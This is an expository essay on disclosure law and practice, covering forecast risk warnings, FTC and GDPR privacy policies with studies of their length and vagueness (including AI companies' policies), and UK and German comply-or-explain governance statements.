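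In private lawsuits under this rule, silence can now be safer than a general warning, because investors can claim that the warning was misleading. But silence is a poor strategy for a company that publishes forecasts. In Cazier, McMullin and Treu's sample, judges most often rejected warnings for omitting a material risk, and a rejection made dismissal much less likely. After *Macquarie*, companies therefore have the most reason to stay silent about facts that have little to do with their forecasts.

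The decision does not reduce the legal risk of precise disclosure, so it does not encourage companies to be precise. The Court also did not say how much a company must disclose once it has raised a subject. It expressly left open what counts as a "statement" and when a statement becomes a half-truth. Moab had also accused Macquarie of half-truths, and the Second Circuit took up the case again in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* after the Supreme Court sent it back.

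## Privacy policies under the FTC and the GDPR

A privacy policy tells people what personal data a company collects, why, and who else receives it. The United States relies mainly on content liability. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks the promises in its policy, but federal law mostly doesn't say what the policy must contain. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, adds a content requirement, which lists what the policy must contain, and a duty to write clearly.

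### The American rule against deception

Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2014) write in *Privacy Harms and the Effectiveness of the Notice and Choice Framework* that the FTC and the White House had spent fifteen years promoting "notice and choice", in which companies describe what they do with data and customers decide whether to accept it. Belcheva, Ermakova and Fabian (2023) explain in *Understanding Website Privacy Policies* that the FTC's principles were only recommendations. Congress passed laws for particular kinds of data, such as a 1998 law on children's data, and some states went further. For example, a 2003 California law required commercial websites to post a privacy policy if they collected personal data from Californians.

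The FTC can enforce a policy because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if:

- it says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead them
- consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances would be misled
- the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about the product

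The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, and it presumes that express claims are material. This is an easier test than the one for investors suing under Rule 10b-5, who must show at least recklessness. But consumers cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It usually negotiates a consent order, a settlement that often lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order.

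The deception rule alone gives a company a reason to promise little, because it can't break a promise it never made. A company can also weaken its policy for data it collects in the future, but it has less freedom with data it already holds. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, of unfairly applying a weaker policy to information that customers had provided under a stricter one.

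### Three broken promises

Toysmart, an online toy store, told customers that it would "never" share their personal information with a third party. It closed in May 2000 and tried to sell its customer list to pay its creditors. The FTC sued that July and agreed to a settlement that let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer in a related market that would honor the policy. Some of Toysmart's creditors and many state attorneys general objected. In early 2001 a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

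The word "never" made the case easy, because a single sale to anyone would have broken the promise. Other companies learned to avoid such absolute promises. Later in 2000, Amazon revised its policy to say that customer information would be among the assets transferred if another company bought it. Such clauses are now common. They make policies less protective but more candid, since customers learn that their information could be transferred, which Toysmart's policy had ruled out.

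Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, had made a much vaguer promise. It said on its websites that it respected visitors' privacy and had security measures to protect their confidential information. It also ran a service that emailed people reminders to take their medication. In June 2001 an employee announced the end of the service in a message that showed all 669 subscribers' email addresses to every recipient. The FTC argued that Lilly's statements implied it had taken reasonable precautions, when it had neither trained the employee properly nor tested the program that sent the message. Lilly settled in 2002 without paying a fine to the FTC, and agreed to set up a security program and review it every year.

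A company that settles a privacy case with the FTC can face a large penalty if it later violates the settlement order. Google had told Gmail users that it would ask for their consent before using their information for a new purpose. In 2010 it used that information to launch a social network, Buzz. The resulting consent order, which became final in 2011, prohibited Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices. Google then told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep Google's advertising network from tracking them, but it placed tracking cookies on their devices anyway. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle the FTC's claim that it had violated the order, without admitting liability. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of its own earlier order.

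### How settlements became a body of law

Courts have ruled on few of these cases because nearly every company settles. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the settlements still work much like common law, the rules that judges build case by case. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders, and privacy lawyers study them to predict what it will do. A company that wants to avoid trouble therefore treats another company's settlement as a precedent, even though it isn't binding.

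Solove and Hartzog also describe how the content of this law grew. The FTC began by enforcing explicit promises, then interpreted general ones, as in the Lilly case. It also considered what else consumers saw, such as a website's design and settings, and brought cases over practices it considered unfair regardless of the policy. Its repeated decisions about what "reasonable" security required turned a vague phrase into a fairly detailed standard.

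If they are right, vague wording protects a company less than it seems to, because the FTC can fill in the missing details from industry practice and reasonable customers' expectations. But when a company settles, no judge rules on whether the FTC's reading was correct, so the limits of this body of law are less certain than those of the case law on risk factors.

### Why a vague promise is harder to break

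Suppose a store writes, "We never give your email address to advertisers." One email address in an advertiser's database would prove that false. If the store instead writes, "We may share certain information with trusted partners as appropriate," it can share every address or none without contradicting itself. To prove that this sentence was misleading, an investigator would have to show that customers reasonably took it to mean something narrower.

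The company is also usually the first to interpret its own policy, so vagueness can weaken the policy long before any regulator sees it. Bradley points out in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* that the most frequent readers of these policies are employees, rather than customers, deciding whether a planned use of data is allowed. A policy restrains these employees only if it requires them to protect the data even when read in the company's favor. The sentence about advertisers passes this test, but the one about trusted partners does not.

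Vague wording carries some legal risk. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, by Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues, examines mismatches between what policies mean and what users think they mean, and raises the possibility that a misunderstood policy could itself count as unfair or deceptive. A store that sells every customer's address but writes that it "may" share "certain" information has much the same problem as Alphabet had when it warned of security breaches as a hypothetical risk.

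Many companies made precise claims that anyone could check and disprove, so fear of the FTC did not shape every sentence of their policies. Marotta-Wurgler's *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (2016) found that 27% of 249 policies claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline, and that these policies were generally inconsistent with its requirements. Marotta-Wurgler's *Understanding Privacy Policies* (2016), a version of the research covering 261 policies, found that the average policy met only 39% of the FTC's 2012 guidelines. Falsely claiming to follow a guideline is a clear case of deception, so the companies that did this either had not checked whether they complied or did not expect the FTC to check.

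### Ambiguity with and without required content

Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, asked directly whether policies are clearer when the government regulates their content. From 15 policies in different industries they compiled 40 vague terms, which they sorted into four types:

- conditions, such as "as needed"
- generalizations, such as "typically"
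- words about possibility, such as "may"
- loose quantities, such as "certain" or "some"

They then built a score for how vague a policy is relative to others, and compared policies written under market pressure alone with two groups that followed government standards. Bank notices that used a federal model form were less vague than the policies companies had drafted freely. This suggests that regulation can reduce ambiguity. But a model form supplies much of the wording as well as the topics, so a list of required topics might not have the same effect if companies still chose their own words. The sample was also small, and banks differ from other companies in other ways besides the form.

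### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers companies that handle EU residents' data even if they are based elsewhere, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. Three of its articles set out what a company must tell people:

- Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access, in "clear and plain language".
- Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person concerned. The company must state, among other things, who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights the person has.
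- Article 14 covers data from other sources. The company must also say what categories of data it obtained and where they came from.

The Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, advised against qualifiers such as "may", "might", "some" and "often" in its guidance on these articles. One of its examples of poor practice is "We may use your personal data to develop new services", because readers can't tell what the services are or how their data would help. Under the guidance, a company that uses such language should be able to show why it was unavoidable.

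Demanding definite statements is more reasonable for a privacy policy than for a forecast, because a company knows, or could find out, whether it sells email addresses. In a privacy policy, "may" often means only that the company wants to keep its options open.

Italy's dispute with OpenAI shows how enforcement can change a privacy policy. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, partly because it thought OpenAI had not told people enough about how it used their data. A month later, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI expanded its policy to explain its legal basis for using data, how it trained its models and its rules on children's consent. It also published separate documents on model development and on how to opt out of training. The authority later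 fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to meet the GDPR's transparency rules and for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed.

The new text came well before the fine, so the ban is more likely to have prompted it. A company also starts losing customers as soon as it is banned, whereas a fine may arrive years later. The authority objected to OpenAI's use of data as well as its notices, so the case isn't a test of liability for unclear wording alone.

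### More topics, not always more detail

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known before-and-after comparison. It compares earlier and later versions of 6,278 English-language policies, one set from websites popular in EU countries and another from websites around the world. The average policy grew by about 35% in the EU set, from 1,936 words to 2,621, and by about 25% in the worldwide set.

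Much of the new text covered subjects companies had previously neglected. The share of EU policies that discussed how long the company kept data rose by about half, and the share that explained how users could see or change their data rose by about a fifth. But the average EU policy met only 59% of the seven GDPR requirements that the researchers could test by computer. Only 41% of EU policies said what kinds of data the company had obtained from sources other than the user, the lowest rate for any of the seven.

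Linden and colleagues also measured specificity, using eight questions about matters such as what data a company shares and how it collects them. For most questions, a program found the relevant passages and calculated:

- specificity = 1 − (passages that leave the matter unspecified ÷ all passages on the matter)

Suppose a policy has four passages about shared data, and three of them name the kind of data. Its score is 1 − 1 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If the company then adds a passage about sharing data when the law requires it, without naming the kind of data, the score falls to 1 − 2 ÷ 5 = 0.60, although the earlier passages haven't changed.

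Averaged over the eight questions, 25.2% of EU policies became more specific and 22.7% became less specific. The website Legacy.com's policy became more specific by explaining that the site collected names and email addresses when users registered, where it had previously only listed the data. The policy of the Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy group, became less specific when it added that the group might release information to comply with the law or share it in an "organizational restructuring", without naming the kind of information. Companies that tried to cover everything the law might require often added similarly vague sentences.

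A policy's score can therefore drop because the policy gained a general sentence, even if it lost no specific ones. The researchers could not check the specificity scores against human readers, but they did check their measure of which topics a policy covered. The program's answers about topics differed from those of legal experts on 10% of questions, while the experts differed from each other on 7%.

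They also asked 470 people to rate screenshots of policies from before and after the GDPR. Agreement that an EU policy looked clean and simple rose from 59.2% to 62.5% of ratings, while the change for the worldwide set was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants to judge the look of the page and not to read it, so the study shows a slight improvement in the layout of EU policies but did not test whether people understood the text.

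### Two decades of longer and vaguer policies

Privacy policies had been getting longer since long before the GDPR. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected 56,416 policy texts from 1996 to 2021, mostly from popular websites. The average length rose from 1,146 words in 2000 to 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. At 250 words a minute, the average policy in 2021 took 17 minutes to read. Someone who read the policies of every website they visited would have spent more than 400 hours a year reading them.

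*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos and Mayer, 2020) covers the largest collection, with 1,071,488 policies from more than 130,000 websites. Over twenty years the policies doubled in length and their reading level rose by a full school grade. Amos and Mayer compared the policies with earlier measurements of what websites did. They found that companies consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies, so a longer policy may still omit a practice that users would want to know about.

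Belcheva and colleagues searched about 910,000 of these policies for the 40 vague terms that Reidenberg and colleagues had compiled. The share of sentences with at least one such term rose from 38% in 2001 to 47% in 2019. They also trained a language model on 4,500 sentences that people had rated for clarity, and it classified more sentences as vague and fewer as clear over time. The model put only about 60% of test sentences in the correct one of four categories, so the word count is the stronger evidence, although a word such as "may" isn't always vague in context.

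Privacy policies also became more reassuring in tone, and by 2019 two-thirds included a phrase such as "we value your privacy" or "we take your privacy and security seriously". These phrases contain almost no commitments that a regulator could test, although the Lilly case shows that they can sometimes have legal consequences.

In *Evolution of Composition, Readability, and Structure of Privacy Policies over Two Decades*, Adhikari, Das and Dewri trained a program to sort every sentence in the same million-policy collection by topic. From 2000 to 2017, more than half of policies omitted users' rights to see, correct or delete their data. By 2019 more than 70% covered these rights, though about 40% of policies still didn't state how long the company kept data. Sentences on users' rights and data retention had usually been close together, but after 2018 companies scattered them more widely through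 the policy, so a reader looking for one answer might have to search several sections.

### Where the studies disagree

Wagner found obfuscating words in 72% of sentences in 2021, far above the 47% that Belcheva and colleagues reported for 2019. Policies can't have changed that much in two years. Wagner used a different word list, which includes adjectives such as "significant" and "acceptable", and a sample with more popular websites. Belcheva and colleagues found that popular websites tend to have vaguer policies. Both studies show vagueness increasing, and that trend is more reliable than either percentage.

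Studies disagree on whether privacy policies have become harder to read. Wagner used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer, and found that the average dropped from 37 in 2001 to 34 in 2011 and 31 in 2021, close to the score of an academic article. Adhikari and colleagues used the same formula but concluded that readability had stayed more or less steady. They scored each topic separately, which removes the effect of companies adding more text on difficult subjects, and sorted the results into broad bands such as "difficult". A six-point drop over twenty years could easily go undetected in this kind of analysis.

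Even measurements of sentence length depend on the software. Linden and colleagues found an average of about 50 words per sentence in EU policies after the GDPR, while Wagner counted about 27 in 2018. Programs can split sentences differently, especially in long lists. Amos and Mayer, Belcheva and colleagues, and Adhikari and colleagues all used the same collection, so their shared results are not three independent findings.

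### The law's effect and the general trend

The timing strongly suggests that the GDPR made policies longer. About 20% of the websites in Wagner's sample changed their policies in a normal month, but more than 40% did in mid-2018. Policies that mentioned the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words between March and June 2018, while those that didn't grew by 159, a change too small to be statistically significant. Policies grew by an average of about 200 words a year over the decade to 2021, so those that mentioned the GDPR added more than four years' worth of text in three months.

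The same thing happened when a broad California privacy law took effect in 2020. Policies that mentioned it grew by 1,104 words in six months, while the others became slightly shorter. This second jump makes it unlikely that new technology or some other event in 2018 caused the first.

The groups already differed, however. A company that mentions the GDPR probably has customers in Europe and may be larger and do more with data. Mentioning the law also takes words, so the comparison partly selects policies that grew. Linden and colleagues found a difference of about ten percentage points in growth between their EU and worldwide sets. This probably understates the law's effect, because many companies outside Europe also had to comply, or chose to, and 398 policies were in both sets.

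The GDPR is a much weaker explanation for vagueness. The share of sentences with vague terms had been rising since 2001, and policies that mentioned the GDPR had only about two percentage points fewer clear sentences than the others. Wagner found that the number of obfuscating words in the median policy rose from 227 to 304 between March 2018 and June 2020, but mainly because policies were longer. The share of sentences containing such words continued its steady rise. A more direct sign of vagueness after the GDPR was that more companies mentioned generic security measures and fewer mentioned specific ones, such as secure data transfer.

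FTC enforcement might have contributed to the longer trend, since it began in the late 1990s and gives companies a reason to avoid narrow commitments in their policies. None of these studies tests this, because they have no comparison group of similar companies outside the FTC's jurisdiction. Over the same years, companies also began to collect more kinds of data for more purposes, which could also explain the trend.

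### What a regulator can check

*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato 2024) explains why a law can produce more information without producing clearer writing. A regulator can check fairly objectively whether a policy states how long a company keeps data, but deciding whether the language is "clear and plain" takes judgment. If a regulator has too little money to check both, companies will expect it to concentrate on the required contents.

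Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose a policy that escapes challenge is worth 10 to a company. Including the required information costs 3, and making the policy readable costs another 3. A regulator that checks for missing information detects it 90% of the time, and one that checks readability detects bad writing 60% of the time. If the regulator finds either fault, the company gets nothing.

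| What the company expects the regulator to check | Neither requirement met | Complete but hard to read | Complete and readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required information only | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Information and readability | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

A company that expects only the first check writes a complete but unreadable policy, which is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If it expects both checks, the same policy has a 60% chance of failing and is worth only 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so the company makes its policy clear as well as complete.

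To test the model, Ganglmair and colleagues used more than 585,000 policies that over 75,000 German companies posted between 2014 and 2021. After the GDPR, the amount of required disclosure rose by 50% to 80%, depending on the measure. Readability changed much less, declining slightly on one index and improving slightly on another. In a chapter summarizing the research, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato describe the average effect as a decline.

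In Germany, 16 state authorities enforce the same law with different budgets. In states where the authority had more money per company, readability declined less, but disclosure was no higher. Companies in industries with a history of enforcement by the British regulator also did better on readability. Budgets aren't set at random, so companies in well-funded states may differ in other ways. But the researchers had predicted this pattern, and it would be hard to explain if stronger enforcement simply frightened companies into writing obscurely.

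This evidence concerns liability for writing unclearly rather than for breaking a promise. Under the FTC's deception rule, a company usually reduces its risk by promising less. Under Article 12, a vague sentence can itself be the violation, so vagueness carries a penalty, as it did in the earlier example of a developer choosing between two sentences. The German results suggest that such a penalty works only to the extent that companies expect someone to impose it.

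### AI companies' privacy policies

Tao and colleagues studied the privacy documents of 11 AI companies from five countries up to August 2025. They collected 74 versions of the main policies from nine of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. They used only AI-specific documents for Google and Meta, because those companies' main policies cover their whole business.

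The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average website policy in 2019 but fewer than the 4,191-word average in Wagner's 2021 sample of mostly popular websites. Their length may therefore be typical of well-known online services. The AI policies were also vague, but became slightly less so. The share of sentences with at least one obfuscating word fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, compared with 72% for general websites in 2021. The number of such words still rose from about 200 per policy to about 300 because the policies grew longer.

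Some edits weakened the companies' commitments and others strengthened them. Mistral changed its statement that it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of public data to say "good practices". In the European version of its policy, OpenAI once deleted "may" from a sentence about aggregating users' data, so that the sentence described an actual practice rather than a possible one. It later put the word back, despite the official European guidance. In another document, OpenAI made a commitment on storing personal information stricter by adding "only".

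OpenAI also replaced references to California's privacy law with "local law" and renamed the section so that it could cover several states. The section is now less specific, and a Californian who wants to know which rights apply has to look elsewhere. But the change may be a sensible response to the growing number of state laws, since the company doesn't have to rewrite the section whenever another state passes one.

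Some companies seem to have borrowed text from other companies' privacy policies. In 2023 Anthropic's policy described how the company collected feedback when users rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Policies from xAI and Alibaba later contained very similar passages, with small changes such as "input" for "prompt". Tao and colleagues think companies may borrow wording when they describe a new kind of data, to avoid leaving something out.

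Companies often rewrote their privacy policies when they launched new products. Mistral's policy said that the company did not collect private or customer data, but this changed in December 2023, when it launched products that did. Companies also usually changed their policies after legal or regulatory action against them, but more slowly. Irish regulators went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train xAI's Grok models, and xAI added a section for Europe to its policy nearly three months later. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was aimed mostly at federal agencies, had no visible effect on the policies. Tao and colleagues present these patterns as correlations, not proof of cause.

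They suggest three reasons for the remaining vagueness: AI systems behave unpredictably, laws differ between countries, and products change so fast that a concrete statement may soon be wrong. The last reason is similar to the argument that liability discourages precision, since an outdated promise can become deceptive. But a company could also avoid that risk by updating its policy with each release. OpenAI's policy had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, so frequent revision is possible.

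## Comply-or-explain statements on corporate governance

Listed companies in the UK must report each year on how they run their boards. The system relies on shareholders, more than courts, to judge the reports. The reports still contain a good deal of boilerplate, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not its main cause.

### A code that allows exceptions

The London Stock Exchange and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury, which in 1992 published a code of good practice for the boards of listed companies. One of the code's rules, still in force, is that the same person should not be both chair and chief executive.

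The committee knew that no single set of rules would suit every company, so it let companies depart from the code. They only had to state in the annual report whether they complied, identify any departures and give reasons, an arrangement known as comply-or-explain. *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) reports that more than fifty countries have since imitated the code.

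The FRC now maintains the code, and the UK's listing rules make the comply-or-explain statement compulsory. A company may combine the jobs of chair and chief executive, but it breaks the listing rules if it hides this or gives no reason. The code leaves shareholders to judge the quality of the reason, and they can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares. In 2012 the FRC rejected the idea that regulators should check explanations.

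Shareholders may not read the explanations closely. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) summarizes a study by MacNeil and Li of 18 large companies that repeatedly departed from the code. Investors seemed to judge the departures by how well the companies' shares had performed. If so, a company with a rising share price has little reason to explain itself carefully.

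### Seven characteristics of an explanation

Shrives and Brennan propose seven characteristics for judging an explanation. To see how they work, suppose that two companies have each combined the roles of chair and chief executive. The first writes:

> The roles of chair and chief executive were combined during the year. This was considered to be appropriate in the circumstances and in the best interests of shareholders.

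The second writes:

> Under Provision A.2.1, one person should not be both chair and chief executive. We have not followed this rule since March 3, when our chief executive, Ann Reed, died. Our chair, Tom Hale, took over her job because he ran our Leeds plant for nine years and we must finish its repairs by August. To limit the risk of one person holding so much power, Priya Shah, our senior independent director, leads every board meeting at which we review his work and must approve any contract above £2 million. We have hired a search firm and will name a new chief executive by October 31.

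| Characteristic | What scores best | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Start or end of a separate governance report | Inside the directors' report | Start of the governance report |
| Comprehensiveness | Number of the provision, next to a tailored explanation | No number | Number and explanation together |
| Originality | Wording not copied from others | Would suit any company | Would suit only this one |
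| Length | 100 to 199 words | 28 words | 107 words |
| Complexity | High Flesch readability score, few passive sentences | About 57; both sentences passive | About 71; no passive sentences |
| Specificity | Reasons particular to the company | General | Specific |
| Attestation | Auditor draws attention to inadequate disclosure | No comment | No comment |

Shrives and Brennan count length in a company's favor because explanations are usually so brief. They mark down very short explanations, but also those of more than 200 words, and concede that their length bands are somewhat arbitrary. They object to the passive voice because it hides who made the decision. A reader who sees "This was considered to be appropriate" can't tell whether the independent directors agreed or the chair decided alone.

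The last row is the same for both companies because auditors did very little checking. They had to review only nine of the code's provisions, and for those they had to check only whether the company had disclosed a departure, not whether its reason made sense.

### Explanations at large UK companies

Shrives and Brennan applied these tests to companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. They compared the first year of the 2003 code with the first year of the 2010 code.

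| Measure | 2004/05 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclosing a departure | 75% | 47% |
| Of these, placed explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Of these, gave the provision's number with the description | 36% | 58% |
| Average length of an explanation | 74 words | 87 words |
| Average Flesch score | 23 | 23 |
| Average share of passive sentences | 29% | 27% |
| Specific explanations | 45% | 40% |
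| General explanations | 25% | 33% |
| Missing or inadequate explanations | 30% | 27% |

Companies improved most on the features that are easiest to check, such as whether they gave the number of the provision they did not follow. Their reasons did not become more specific, and nearly all remained difficult to read. German companies responded similarly to the GDPR, adding the required information to their privacy policies without making them much clearer.

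The averages combine different results for larger and smaller companies. Among the 100 largest, the share of explanations that were specific rose from 39% to 51%, but the change was not statistically significant. Among the next 250, the share fell from 47% to 35%, a statistically significant change. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies took more care because they attract more attention.

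Vague explanations that gave no real reason were a bigger problem than copied ones. Shrives and Brennan ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through Turnitin, which universities use to detect plagiarism. Just over a third matched student essays, presumably because the students had quoted the companies. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the shared words came from the code.

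Auditors used almost identical wording, and none raised a concern about any company. In 2004/05 the auditors of six companies referred to the seven provisions they had to review under the previous code instead of the nine in the code then in force. They had evidently reused old text without checking it.

Convenience, inattentive readers and a wish to avoid awkward questions are more likely causes of these results than fear of liability. A vague explanation gives a company little legal protection, because the code allows departures and courts rarely judge the reasons for them.

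### Claiming compliance to avoid explaining

A company can also avoid writing an explanation by claiming full compliance. In November 2020 the FRC published a review of 100 companies' reports under its 2018 code. Its chief executive, Jon Thompson, complained that companies too often seemed to aim for "strict compliance" and box-ticking (IAS Plus, *FRC disappointed with the response to the 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code*, 2020).

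The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) reports that the companies in the review acknowledged 74 departures, but the FRC considered only four of the explanations high quality. Sixteen companies admitted departing from the provision on the chair's independence, and none explained it satisfactorily. One wrote only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively."

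Several companies departed from the code without admitting it, including some that claimed full compliance. The code recommends that a chair serve no more than nine years on the board, but one company whose chair had served more than 20 did not acknowledge a departure. Others wrote that they had complied "other than where expressly stated below", which left readers to search the report for the exceptions.

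Undeclared departures from the code were common on pensions. The 2018 code called for executives' pension contributions to match those of the workforce. According to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021), only 16% of the companies in the 2020 sample that had not yet matched them declared a departure. That 16% was 11 companies, so about 69 of the 100 companies sampled must have had unmatched contributions, and nearly 60 failed to disclose the departure.

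A false claim of compliance is a different failure from boilerplate because it hides the company's departure from the code. Shareholders who read a vague explanation at least learn of the departure and can ask about it. Text measures would miss a false claim because they don't test whether a statement is true.

Some companies change their boards to avoid having to explain. A company might replace a chair who knows the business well only because the chair has reached the code's nine-year limit. Its statement of compliance would be true, but shareholders might be worse off. Shrives and Brennan worry that companies have come to see explaining as a kind of failure, although the code treats a well-explained departure as legitimate.

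Investors may encourage this. Flockhart (2026), in *Corporate Reporting*, notes concerns that some of them prefer full compliance to an approach tailored to the company. If investors count departures instead of reading the reasons, a company that explains a departure well will fare worse with them than one that falsely claims compliance, unless someone checks the claim.

In an earlier study, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud examined 1,576 departures from the code at FTSE 350 companies between 1998 and 2004. *Exploring the Quality of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, a study of Mauritius, reports that they found companies with poor explanations moved to compliance faster than those with better ones. That would be a good result if companies with no real reason to depart had reformed their boards. But the data came from the companies' own disclosures, so some of the new compliance may have existed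 only on paper.

### The 2021 guidance and its results

The FRC's guidance of February 2021 told companies that a good explanation should:

- name the provision and describe the background
- give a convincing rationale for the alternative
- consider the risks and describe what the company is doing about them
- state when the company intends to comply, if it does
- be understandable and persuasive

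The second company's explanation above covers all five points. The first company's covers none of them properly.

In the FRC's next review, in November 2021, 43% of companies with unmatched pensions declared this as a departure from the code, up from 16%. But the explanations had not significantly improved, and most still lacked supporting information or used boilerplate. The guidance seems to have made companies more honest about whether they had departed from the code without making them much more informative about why. Only a small minority of companies blamed their departures on the pandemic, though it might have changed boards' plans.

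The FRC also wrote that too many companies were still "misleading the reader" about their compliance. It lacked the powers it wanted to act against inadequate explanations, but expected the regulator planned to replace it to have them.

In the FRC's samples of 100 companies, the number disclosing at least one departure then fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (*Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting*, 2025). Pensions probably account for part of the drop, since 27 companies declared a departure from the pension provision in 2021 and only three explained one in 2025. The figures don't show how much of the remaining decline came from better governance and how much from companies not disclosing departures.

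The 2025 review still found boilerplate in many places, such as "People are central to our success". It also compared two companies' explanations for not hiring an outsider to review the board's performance. In the weaker one, the company said only that its internal questionnaire was anonymous and therefore sufficient. In the stronger one, the company said that an outside review had been due in 2021, that repeated board changes had made it seem of limited use each year, and that the directors would reconsider in 2025.

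A specific explanation can be valuable even if the reason is unconvincing. A skeptical shareholder might find the stronger explanation less reassuring, because it reveals that the company had put off the review for years, but it gives that shareholder enough information to object.

### Reporting under the 2024 code

A revised code took effect in January 2025. It places more emphasis on outcomes, so companies should report both what the board discussed and what changed as a result of its decisions.

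The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) announced the first results in November 2026. Of 100 companies, 39 disclosed a departure from the Code, up from 25 the year before. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and time in office, and annual reviews of the board. Some companies explained the risks and what they were doing about them, but the FRC found the quality of explanations inconsistent. Too many reports still described what the board had reviewed or decided without saying what changed.

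If both samples were random, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time, so the increase is probably real. The FRC presents it as companies actively using the code's flexibility. But companies could also have departed from the code more often, or become more willing to admit it. Small companies departed slightly more often than others, so a change in the mix of companies could explain some of the increase too.

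Provision 29, the code's main new provision, has not yet had a visible effect on reporting. It strengthens boards' accountability for risk management and internal controls, but it applies only to financial years starting in 2026 or later, so companies will first report on it in 2027. In the 2026 review, 92 of the 100 companies said they were preparing for it.

### Germany's statutory declaration

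Germany adopted a similar code in 2002 but gave it a firmer legal basis. Under its Stock Corporation Act, the boards of a listed company must declare each year that they have complied and will comply with the code's recommendations, or list any they have not followed or will not follow. Because a statute requires the declaration, a wrong one can have legal consequences.

Seidl and colleagues compared statements that 129 UK and 128 German companies published in 2006. At that time, the German statute required companies to disclose departures from the governance code but not to give reasons. The code itself asked for reasons in a separate report. German companies therefore had a strong legal incentive to disclose their departures but a weak one to explain them.

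| Measure | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions in the code | 48 | 82 |
| Companies declaring full compliance | 52% | 14% |
| Average number of declared departures | 1.07 | 4.40 |
| Departures disclosed without a reason or a description of the alternative | 15% | 39% |
| Explanations with no real content | 9% | 9% |
| Explanations based on the company's situation | About 50% | About 20% |

German companies declared more departures than UK companies, partly because the German code was longer. But they also departed from a larger share of their code's provisions, 5.4% on average compared with 2.2% in the UK. CeWe Color, a photo-printing company, gave one of the explanations with no real content, saying in effect that it had departed from a provision because it wanted to continue its existing practice.

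The results are what we would expect from the legal rules. Companies admitted more departures where a false declaration could have legal consequences, and many gave no reasons where the law did not require them. The UK's high rate of full compliance may also be overstated, because Seidl and colleagues relied on what companies declared, and the FRC's later reviews found companies that wrongly claimed to comply.

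However, the two countries differed in other ways that could also explain the pattern. The German code was only four years old, while most of the UK provisions had existed for more than a decade. The German companies were also much smaller on average, and many had a controlling family or other dominant shareholder who could privately ask the directors for their reasons.

For one common departure from the German code, a desire to keep high pay private is a more likely explanation than fear of liability. The code recommended that companies disclose each executive's pay, but more than half did not. Shrives and Brennan cite a study of 150 German companies by Andres and Theissen, which found that those paying their executives more than average were less likely to follow this recommendation.

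Another 19% of the German explanations, compared with 7% of the UK ones, argued that a provision was wrong in principle. Many German companies objected to a rule that directors should personally pay part of any claim covered by their liability insurance. Such objections aren't quite what the system is for, since companies were supposed to justify departures by their own circumstances, but they can improve a code. UK companies persistently refused to follow a rule that kept chairs off the committee that sets executives' pay, and the rule was eventually changed.

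### Differences within and across countries

Companies in one country all face the same law, so comparing them avoids many of these problems. In *What determines the informativeness of firms' explanations for deviations*, Hooghiemstra (2012) studied Dutch listed companies from 2005 to 2009, scoring a missing explanation as 1, a generic one as 2 and a company-specific one as 4. According to Shrives and Brennan's summary, explanations were less informative at companies with weaker boards, more debt, more dispersed shareholders and fewer analysts following them.

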